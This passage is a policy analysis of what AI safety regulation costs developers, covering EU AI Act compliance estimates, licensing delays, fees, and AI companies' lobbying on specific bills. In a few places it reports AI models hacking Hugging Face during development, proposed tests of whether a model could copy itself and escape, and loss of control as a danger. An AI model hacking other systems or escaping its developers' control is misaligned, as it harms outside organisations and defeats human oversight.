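*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated the cost of complying with the EU's planned rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that grade students or help run critical infrastructure. The European Commission ordered the study from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The team listed the tasks each rule would create and took the time for each from standard tables that Germany's statistical office uses to measure paperwork. They then checked the results in workshops with experts and companies, and against the cost of similar procedures for products such as medical devices.

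For a product that cost €170,000 to develop, compliance cost €29,277, or 17 per cent. Of this, €10,733 went on making the system robust and accurate and €7,764 on human oversight. The rest went on training data, record-keeping and information for users. The researchers cut their estimate for 2025 by about 36 per cent, to roughly €18,700, because companies would do some of this work without a law and would get better at it with practice.

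Certification would add €16,800 to €23,000 per product. A company might also need a new quality management system, a set of documented procedures for building and checking its products, which would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A startup that needed one for a single €170,000 product would spend more on the system than on the product. A company with ten such products could spread the set-up cost across them and pay as little as €19,300 for each. These figures support the claim that compliance costs are a barrier to entry for small companies.

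Renda and colleagues left out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants because it varies so much between companies. Small firms without their own legal staff are the most likely to need them, so the study probably understates those firms' costs. Renda and colleagues also warned that qualified testing bodies were in extremely short supply and that certification could be much more expensive in the law's early years.

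The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the Center had probably applied the 17 per cent to all spending on AI. The study that produced the 17 per cent figure had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, and estimated that the Act would cost the global AI industry €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025.

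The Center also claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thought the Center had added the highest cost of setting up a quality system to a year's maintenance. That total is fair only for a company that starts without such a system. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission also rejected the figure. CEPS was defending its own work, but it was right about the economy-wide total. The Center was closer to the truth about the worst-placed small firms, whose costs CEPS called relevant.

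Neither side estimated how many companies would give up. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that total compliance costs leave out such market effects, including disproportionate harm to small firms and higher prices for customers. The 2021 study also predates the EU's duties for general-purpose models, so its figures can't be used for frontier developers.

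### What frontier rules cost

In its analysis of SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing to train. This is a judgement about which developers could afford to comply, and it includes no estimate of what compliance would cost.

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) analysed SB 53 in August 2025, when the bill still required annual outside audits from 2030. The committee reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, for eight staff and some consultants. It gave no figure for developers' costs. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators later dropped the audits and raised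 the revenue floor from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

The price of an audit depends mostly on how deep it goes. An auditor might spend a few weeks reading documents or check a company's internal systems continuously. Illinois will require independent audits, which may provide the first real prices.

Reporting duties are cheaper but can last a long time. In the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of very large models report every quarter on their training plans, security and test results. A company that no longer met the conditions for reporting would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal, before the rule took effect.

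Rules on the uses of AI, the kind Ng prefers, can be expensive too. StateScoop reported a legislative estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions in areas such as housing, jobs and health care, could cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) has produced the closest thing to an official cost estimate for an AI licensing agency. In January it reviewed a proposed ballot initiative to create a state AI safety commission, which would certify frontier companies every year and could delay increases in their models' capabilities. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The companies would pay through registration fees and annual assessments of up to 0.5 per cent of their California revenue or, in some cases, of their research spending there.

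The developer's own costs can only be estimated roughly. The Department of Justice's eight positions cost about $250,000 each, including the consultants. Safety researchers at a frontier laboratory earn far more than state lawyers. If each researcher costs $500,000 with overheads, a team of 20 to write the plans, run the tests and deal with auditors would cost $10 million a year. The law would add much less to the costs of a company that already employs such people.

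Automated tests would add little to this cost. In 2025, a Princeton-led team ran more than 21,000 trials of AI agents, across nine models and nine sets of tasks, for about $40,000. Tests that need people, such as a trial of whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work, are much more expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, has had a budget of about £66 million a year.

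### Compared with a training budget

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives training costs for earlier models, using Epoch's estimates. The table compares them with a compliance cost of $10 million. It also includes Arcee AI, an American startup with about 30 staff, which said it had built its Trinity family of open-weight models for $20 million, including salaries.

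| Model or training run | Cost | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $2.1 million | 476 per cent |
| Arcee's Trinity models (to January 2026) | $20 million | 50 per cent |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $41 million | 24 per cent |
| A run of 10^27 FLOP on newer chips | $1.1 billion | 0.9 per cent |

If OpenAI had faced such a cost in 2020, it would have spent nearly five times as much on compliance as on the final training run of GPT-3. At today's frontier, compliance costs about 1 per cent as much as the final training run, and the share is smaller if experiments and staff are included. Amodei predicted that frontier models would cost about $1 billion to train in 2024, and the trend then suggested about $10 billion for the next generation, which would cut the share to 0.1 per cent. The share is large only for developers like Arcee, and the American frontier laws exempt developers of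 that size.

### Licensing and the cost of waiting

Sacks's main complaint about licensing is delay. He predicted that models would wait in a queue to be tested, and said that the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration take "years" to approve new products, as Freedom Bunker reports.

For medicines, he is right only if the time includes the clinical trials. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug in ten months and an urgent one in six, after a preliminary check of up to 60 days. The earlier trials usually take years. The law requires evidence from trials, so it is fair to attribute much of that time to regulation, although a careful company would run some trials anyway. The FAA says a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years to certify, but much of this overlaps with design and flight testing.

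The prices drug companies pay for faster FDA reviews are unusually good evidence of what time is worth to them. In the year to September 2026, the FDA's fee for reviewing an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The agency also gives companies that develop treatments for certain neglected or rare diseases a voucher, which they can sell or use to shorten the review of another drug by about four months. Buyers have commonly paid around $100 million for a voucher, and one paid $350 million in 2015. At $100 million, a buyer pays more than 20 times the review fee to save four months.

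AI developers usually have less time to sell a product than drug companies do. A new drug usually has ten years or more before cheap copies arrive, so a four-month delay takes up about 3 per cent of a 12-year sales life. For a model that sells for only 18 months, the same delay would take up 22 per cent.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared the testing he wants for AI with that of cars, aeroplanes and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He also wanted the FDA to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, so he seems to share some of Sacks's impatience with the agency. American car makers don't need federal safety approval before they sell a car. They certify for themselves that it meets federal standards, and the government can order a recall. A similar rule for AI would cause almost no delay, but a recall would not work for an open-weight model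 that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Queues and scarce testers

A licensing agency can have long queues even when it has enough staff on average, because applications arrive irregularly and some tests take longer than others. Suppose one team can test two models a month, and both arrivals and testing times vary at random. If m is the number of models the team can test in a month and a is the number that arrive, the standard queueing formula gives an average time from application to decision, in months, of

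1 / (m − a).

With one application a month, a developer waits a month on average. The average wait rises to two months with 1.5 applications a month, and to five months with 1.8. Because waits grow faster as applications increase, a low compute threshold that requires more developers to apply could delay even the developers of the riskiest models.

Fees can shorten the wait for testing by paying for more testers. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews, and the agency hired more reviewers. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from more than 20 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

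Another remedy is a deadline after which the developer may release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines such a framework, in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release theirs if the evaluation ran late. The Institute concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. American drug law before 1962 similarly let applicants proceed if the regulator did not act in time.

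Approval deadlines can cause harm even when officials meet them. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA economists disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, a rushed official who has no good reason to refuse may approve something that needed another month of review.

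Qualified testers are scarce partly because most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. The framework that the Institute examined relies on private assessors, an industry that the Institute notes would have to start from scratch. It suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to check. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* argues that an agency could hire engineers from the companies if it paid them enough. That would take public money, and the first license applicants would wait while the agency recruited.

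### Fees, waivers and official discretion

A flat fee is hardest on small applicants, so the FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application. An assessment that rises with revenue, as in the California initiative, would also lighten the burden on small companies. If a commission cost $50 million a year and five companies shared it equally, each would pay $10 million, about 0.015 per cent of revenue for a company earning $65 billion a year. A startup that receives a waiver must still spend time on the licensing process.

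Who funds a regulator also affects how strict it is likely to be. Tech Trenches criticises Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA-like body because Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the funding and the laboratories to advise on the first tests. In 2024, FINRA received $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from the firms it oversees. The law professor Andrew Tuch read its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned 18 investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered securities offering. Industry funding may not have caused this, but a startup that paid such a body would have some reason to fear stricter treatment than a large member would get.

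Officials can favour established companies without being corrupt. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter built a mathematical model of a regulator that learns about products and wants to keep the public's trust. In the model, larger and older firms did better even though none had captured the regulator. An AI licensing agency that had tested four earlier models from one laboratory would know its methods and whom to call, but would have unanswered questions about a newcomer's first application.

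Government discretion can also hurt the leading companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Kahn, and the British government began to study what losing such models would cost its economy. The restriction came without a licensing law, so companies already face some risk of sudden official decisions. A published procedure with a right of appeal might reduce that risk for everyone.

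### A 75-day hold

The cost of a delay depends on what the developer can sell in the meantime. Suppose a market leader earns $65 billion a year, the rate Kahn reported for Anthropic in August 2026, and its new model would add a fifth to its sales, or $13 billion a year. A competitor with no revenue yet spends $50 million a month on staff and rented chips, and has $100 million left when it finishes training its first model. An agency holds each company's model for 75 days. Apart from the leader's revenue, these numbers are invented.

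| | Market leader | Follower without revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Income during the hold | About $13 billion from existing models | None |
| Cost of the hold | $2.7 billion in lost or postponed sales | $125 million in spending |
| Cost as a share of resources | 4 per cent of annual revenue | 125 per cent of remaining cash |
| Position on day 75 | Releases the new model | Ran out of money on day 60 |

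The leader loses about 21 times as much as the follower, but only the follower fails. With a 30-day hold, the maximum Hassabis proposed, the follower would spend $50 million and survive with $50 million left, while the leader would lose about $1.1 billion.

A follower that knew about the hold from the start could raise the extra $125 million in advance. If investors valued the company at $1 billion before investing, raising $400 million would give them 29 per cent of it and raising $525 million would give them 34 per cent. The founders would give up about five or six more percentage points because of the hold, but the company would survive. A surprise extension is much more dangerous, because a startup that needs money within weeks has little bargaining power. The follower would probably prefer a fixed 75-day hold to one that could last anywhere from 30 to 120 days.

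Exempting the follower reverses the result. If it would have been ready 90 days after the leader, a 75-day hold on the leader alone cuts the lead to 15 days, and investors might find the follower more attractive than before. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would instead restrict the use of a new model to build later ones, and would not stop the company from selling it.

### Can large laboratories simply absorb the costs?

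On 30 November, after Amodei published his principles, Sacks called the expenses "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if a lab sells only one family of models. He said the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted. According to EconoTimes, he also argued that specialised models put pressure on large providers with lower prices and faster responses. Rules that made such models expensive would therefore protect the large providers from some of their cheapest competition.

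Sacks is right that a per-model cost is worse for a company with many models. If each model needed $50,000 of paperwork, a business with 200 custom models would pay $10 million, as much as the team of 20 in the earlier calculation, but only if the law covered every custom model separately. An exemption based on company size, like the one in Anthropic's framework, would protect a startup however many models it made. It would not help a large bank or manufacturer that spent enough on AI to count as a developer.

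Safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. This is a good reason to test some small models for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. But a company that adapts a model to sort invoices probably adds no such danger, so lawmakers could require only the original publisher to run the test. That would put the burden on open-weight publishers. Tech Trenches objects that an American publisher would then face a 30-day hold while a foreign rival could post its model for anyone to download.

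Critics of frontier rules sometimes cite a 2010 study for the US Small Business Administration as evidence that regulation costs small firms more. According to Tech Trenches, which notes that the figures are contested, federal rules cost $10,585 per employee at firms with fewer than 20 staff, 36 per cent more than the $7,755 at firms with more than 500. That is a real disadvantage, but much smaller than the differences in the table of training costs, probably because many rules cost more for a firm with more workers or sales.

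Kahn replies with a quip from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to obey more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn thinks this has become less true in California since SB 53 passed but is still true at the federal level. The comparison makes the current rules look modest, but it doesn't address small companies' worries about future rules.

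While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Mistral co-founder Cédric O warned that fixed compliance costs, if heavy enough, could kill his company of about 20 people. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. In September, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Mistral was far larger by then, so this doesn't show how the duties would have affected it at 20 people. The final text may also have been lighter because of warnings like his.

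### Entry since August 2025

New developers have continued to appear since the rules took effect. Reflection AI, an American startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build frontier open-weight models. Arcee released its largest model in January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect. In March, Yann LeCun's new company AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in Paris, even though he had been one of the loudest critics of AI regulation. The investors in Reflection AI and AMI Labs knew about the EU Act.

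The rules apply only lightly to some of these companies. Arcee's largest model took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, estimated from its published size and training data at six operations per parameter per token. That is above the EU's lower threshold, but well below its threshold for the strictest duties and about one seventy-fifth of California's threshold. Arcee's example shows that a small team can still build a serious model for $20 million, but not how a startup copes with a full set of safety duties.

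Venture funding has grown quickly, but most of it went to a few companies. Crunchbase, which tracks startup investment, counted about $300 billion worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, a record. OpenAI raised $122 billion of this, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $20 billion, together 57 per cent of the total. AI companies as a whole raised about $242 billion, so the others raised about $70 billion between them.

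#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed ones. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months. Hot Air reports that Chinese laboratories released new flagship models almost every month in 2026. One of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November and scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. According to the same article, Chinese open models can be up to 30 times cheaper to use.

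Hot Air is a partisan site that has an interest in showing that American rules are futile, and one index is weak evidence of how models handle difficult work. Developers can also tune models for popular tests. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of training their models on huge numbers of Claude's answers. If that explains much of their progress, the gap might widen again when closed developers restrict access. The closed developers also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between public models understates their technical lead.

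Still, a small public gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety rules have already protected the large laboratories from open models. But it doesn't show that the rules are harmless, because a Chinese company that publishes a model for download can largely ignore an American state's law. A stricter American licence might hold back Reflection and Arcee without restricting Moonshot.

#### Products withheld from Europe

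Large companies have withheld several AI products from Europe, but mostly before the AI Act's duties began and for other reasons. From September 2024, Meta's licences for its Llama models that can interpret images excluded companies based in the EU. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and its dispute with officials was mainly about using personal data for training. Apple announced its AI features for the iPhone in June 2024 and said it would withhold them from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It released them there in April 2025.

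OpenAI excluded the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The AI Act does not apply in Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so the cause is more likely a type of law that all three have in some form, such as privacy or medical rules. Europeans also briefly lost access to a leading model, Fable 5, because of the American restriction rather than European law.

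Withheld products usually come from large companies. Their absence might help a European startup, but it would harm one that needed to build on the missing model. Counting delayed launches therefore gives some idea of what European users lose because of regulation, but it is a poor measure of whether the rules favour incumbents.

### Separating the rules from the cost of computing

Frontier AI was concentrated before any of these rules applied. Computing costs explain much of this, since the cost of a leading training run rose from about $41 million for GPT-4 to over $1 billion three years later. Amodei also says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it needs. Sacks wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly on frontier intelligence", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). If he is right, the duopoly formed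 while American law required little more than published plans and incident reports, so regulation can hardly be its main cause. Townhall's own writer, however, called AI one of the country's most competitive sectors.

The ideal comparison group would be similar developers that the rules do not affect, but none exists. The EU Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and hardly any frontier developer stays out of California. Companies also knew about the Act years before its duties began, so some may have changed their plans early. Investors were putting large sums into AI at the same time, which could hide a fall in entry caused by the rules.

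There has also been little enforcement to study. The Commission had no power to fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Websites that dropped small vendors after the GDPR took many of them back when no fines came, so how companies behave in the first year may not predict how they behave later.

Too few developers reach the frontier each year for even perfect data to show a moderate effect soon. About a dozen developers trained a model above 10^25 FLOP between early 2023 and mid-2025, or roughly five new ones a year. If entry is random at that rate, the count in a typical year will differ from five by about two. If the rules deterred a quarter of newcomers, the average would fall by 1.25 a year, to 3.75. That drop is smaller than the ordinary variation, and it would take about 13 years of counting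 for the total shortfall to reach twice the variation expected from chance.

There are far more firms that fine-tune existing models, so a change in their numbers would show up sooner. Researchers could survey them about cancelled launches, as Janßen and colleagues did with German app developers, and ask how much they had spent on lawyers and safety documents. They could also check whether companies are keeping their revenue just below $500 million. A survey before a stricter federal law takes effect would give them the baseline that the app researchers lacked.

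## What AI companies have asked for, bill by bill

If AI companies use safety rules to hold back competitors, their positions on particular bills should fit that aim. A letter about a bill is better evidence than a speech in favour of regulation, because the bill's terms could bind the company. The table covers the main proposals since 2023 and draws on letters, testimony, public statements and press reports of lobbying. A dash means the company's own position is unclear, not that it was neutral, since trade groups often oppose bills on their members' behalf.

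| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI (Elon Musk) | Venture investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, US Senate, 2023 | Proposed it | Proposed compulsory tests before release | Opposed a new AI agency | Its chief AI scientist opposed it | Musk wanted a regulator | Marc Andreessen opposed it |
| EU AI Act, 2022–25 | Lobbied for lighter duties, later signed the code of practice | Signed the code | Lobbied for lighter duties, later signed the code | Refused to sign the code | Signed only the safety chapter | Some signed a protest letter |
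| California SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Sought changes, then cautiously favoured it | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Accepted it after it passed, sought stricter duties in 2026 | Endorsed it before it passed | — | Welcomed it after it passed | — | Andreessen Horowitz criticised it |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Supported the final law | Criticised the first text, supported the final law | — | — | — | An Andreessen Horowitz partner attacked it |
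| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Had asked for relief from state laws | Opposed | Reportedly lobbied for it | Reportedly lobbied for it | — | Andreessen Horowitz favoured it |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 (limits liability) | Supported | Opposed | — | — | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 (transparency and audits) | Supported | Supported | — | — | — | — |
| Four California bills, 2026 | Supported them in September | — | — | — | — | — |

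### Licensing in Washington, lobbying in Brussels

The critics' best evidence is Altman's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed an agency that would license AI development above a certain capability level and could revoke licences. He also asked for safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and for audits by independent experts. An agency with that power could keep newcomers out, as the trucking regulator in Stigler's article did. But Altman also said that new rules should not stop the work of smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers, and that he had in mind systems more capable than those of 2023.

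Other large companies did not join him in supporting licensing. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked the government to regulate risky uses of AI instead of creating an agency. A few weeks later, Google told the US Commerce Department that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields and argued against a "Department of AI". In June, the investor Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, used Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists in an essay to accuse AI chief executives of seeking a government-protected cartel. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six hearings on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and finds that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

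Amodei testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023. He compared future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, and said that new ones should have to pass rigorous safety tests, including third-party tests, before release. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes the period a little differently. It says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and that Anthropic concluded transparency was the right approach for the time. The company may have changed its mind during those two years. Still, its requests did not become steadily stricter. It asked for compulsory testing when it was a small challenger, focused on transparency laws in 2025, and returned to compulsory testing in 2026.

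OpenAI asked for lighter regulation in Europe. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials the year before not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, which would have brought heavy duties. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark two days later. Endorsing an agency that Congress had not begun to design put little burden on OpenAI, whereas the EU's text would have imposed duties on products it was already selling.

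Mistral had a better claim to be defending small firms. It argued that the EU AI Act should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying models. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for those models, initially without penalties. The negotiators kept binding duties but exempted open models below the strictest tier from some of them. A few months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed some European lawmakers because they had been urged to protect an independent European company. Mistral's fears about cost may well have been sincere, but the episode suggests that startups can oppose rules out of self-interest, just as incumbents can support them for the same reason.

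In the summer of 2025, just before the duties for general-purpose models began, the Commission offered developers a voluntary code of practice they could use to show compliance. Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI signed, and OpenAI (2026) notes in its policy agenda that it was the first American company to do so. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Signing the code was a much smaller concession than supporting the law would have been, because the law was going to apply either way.

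### California in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in an August 2024 letter, arguing that it would slow innovation, drive talent out of California and regulate what should be a federal matter. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta objected to its effect on open models.

In July, Anthropic asked for the bill to penalise companies mainly after a harm had happened, and objected to a new state agency with power to set safety standards. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, accepted several of the requests. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk supported the bill, while Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator campaigned against it on behalf of startups.

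Because of its $100 million cost threshold, the bill would have burdened the established companies and very few of their challengers. A large company gains little from compliance costs that its challengers don't share, and three of the largest companies fought this bill.

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill, based on the advice of experts whom Governor Newsom had convened. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, before the final vote. By then, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), legislators had dropped safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Andreessen Horowitz still objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI, which it thought would squeeze out startups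 and entrench the biggest companies.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed or supported SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls it a law that the company opposed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, counts it among the laws the company "has supported". The evidence from the time is an August 2025 letter in which OpenAI warned Newsom about the cost of fragmented regulation and asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out that the letter never named SB 53, and so describes the later shift as a change of emphasis. That seems fair, though OpenAI was hardly supporting the bill when it asked the governor to avoid separate state rules while the legislature was considering it.

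### New York, and the attempt to bar state laws

In June 2025 Clark said that Anthropic had taken no official position on the RAISE Act, but that the bill seemed too broad and might threaten smaller companies. Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it did not apply to small companies. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz called the bill stupid. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the version that New York's governor later negotiated, which was much closer to SB 53.

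Clark's complaint counts against the critics' view that Anthropic wants to burden startups, since he was asking legislators to spare them. But a company that disliked a bill for other reasons would also say this, because objecting on behalf of small firms sounds better than objecting out of self-interest.

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan, including relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government (Lehane, 2025). Axios (2025) observed the same month that the top companies had moved from begging for regulation to talking about growth and beating China. In May, about two years after proposing licences to one Senate committee, Altman told another that requiring official approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous".

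That month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety law to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to agree. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times, calling it too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

An incumbent that wanted safety rules as a barrier to competitors would be expected to fight the ban, and of the companies in the table only Anthropic clearly did. Supporters of the ban had an argument about competition, since fifty different state laws would impose fifty sets of fixed costs, which a startup would find harder to bear than Google would. But a single federal standard would also have solved that problem, and the House bill didn't include one.

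### Reports in exchange for immunity

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, according to PPC Land. The bill would protect frontier developers from liability when their models cause death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if the AI had helped someone make a chemical or nuclear weapon (Fortune, 2026). According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), the protection applies only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. The bill would therefore protect a developer that was merely careless, provided it had published those reports.

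OpenAI backed SB 3444. Anthropic opposed it, and one of its policy officials, Cesar Fernandez, said that good transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Both companies supported another Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires transparency and independent audits but does not grant the immunity. OpenAI's June policy agenda listed SB 315, but not SB 3444, among the state laws it supported.

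An invented example shows what the immunity is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A developer that would have to pay for the accident saves $80 million on average by taking the precaution, so it has a financial reason to do so. With immunity it saves nothing in court, and only conscience, reputation or another law would make it act. A small developer with $200 million in total can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it $1.6 million on average and it would not pay $50 million even without immunity. Liability has the most effect on companies with a lot to lose, as Rogers found with medical devices, and immunity is worth the most to those same companies.

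### From June to September 2026

In the June essay Amodei argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that leading models could threaten the security of banks, infrastructure and governments. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a compute threshold would undergo compulsory testing by a government agency or an authorised private body for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the first three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic had reason to think about these, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, as CNA reports, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced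 models for nearly three weeks.

OpenAI changed its requests after its models hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 had not covered that hack, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). On 22 August, Chen (2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*) reported that the company wanted the law amended. The changes would require developers to watch for models trying to break through other organisations' security during training and testing, and to protect their own systems throughout development.

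The call for national rules followed on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for binding rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds to this list compulsory pre-deployment evaluations of a model's alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. She says that a company asking to be regulated is usually asking for a particular kind of regulation. OpenAI had already introduced such an alignment evaluation for its GPT-6 Astra, before wider use inside the company.

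Lehane said that the rules should cover the handful of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems, and should spare startups and researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier". He also opposed using safety law to restrict open models. His position addresses most of Sacks's complaint about small firms, but not the case of the startup most likely to threaten OpenAI, one that gets near the frontier. A rule based purely on capability would cover that startup, whereas a revenue floor would exempt it for a while.

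OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, on organisations that assess AI risk, standards for AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. The company had previously lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could not have changed a vote there. It also came too late to do much for the first two, which Newsom signed that same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, or the day before, according to Stanciuc. Lehane said OpenAI supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, so the company did take a position on at least one bill still under consideration.

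### Anthropic's October draft

The Anthropic draft that Politico published on 16 October contained new duties for frontier developers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, they would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson calling these "sensible policies".

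The anger was mostly about how the government could stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, an outside evaluator registered with the Commerce Department examines the developer, which may pay for the work as long as the fee does not depend on the result. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk must tell the department within 72 hours. The department can then halt the model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the draft's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend the model.

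Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found more obstacles in the text. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model in use. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, but the FRONTIER Act gives officials strong rule-making powers.

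Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the thresholds by saying they came from California law. The numbers do come from California's SB 53, but there they help define the catastrophes a developer must plan for. In Anthropic's draft they set the point at which the government may intervene, so a high number limits the government. The word "imminent" might limit it further, because a judge could reasonably hesitate to apply it to a model with a 2 per cent chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people within the next few years, even though the expected number of deaths would be 2,000.

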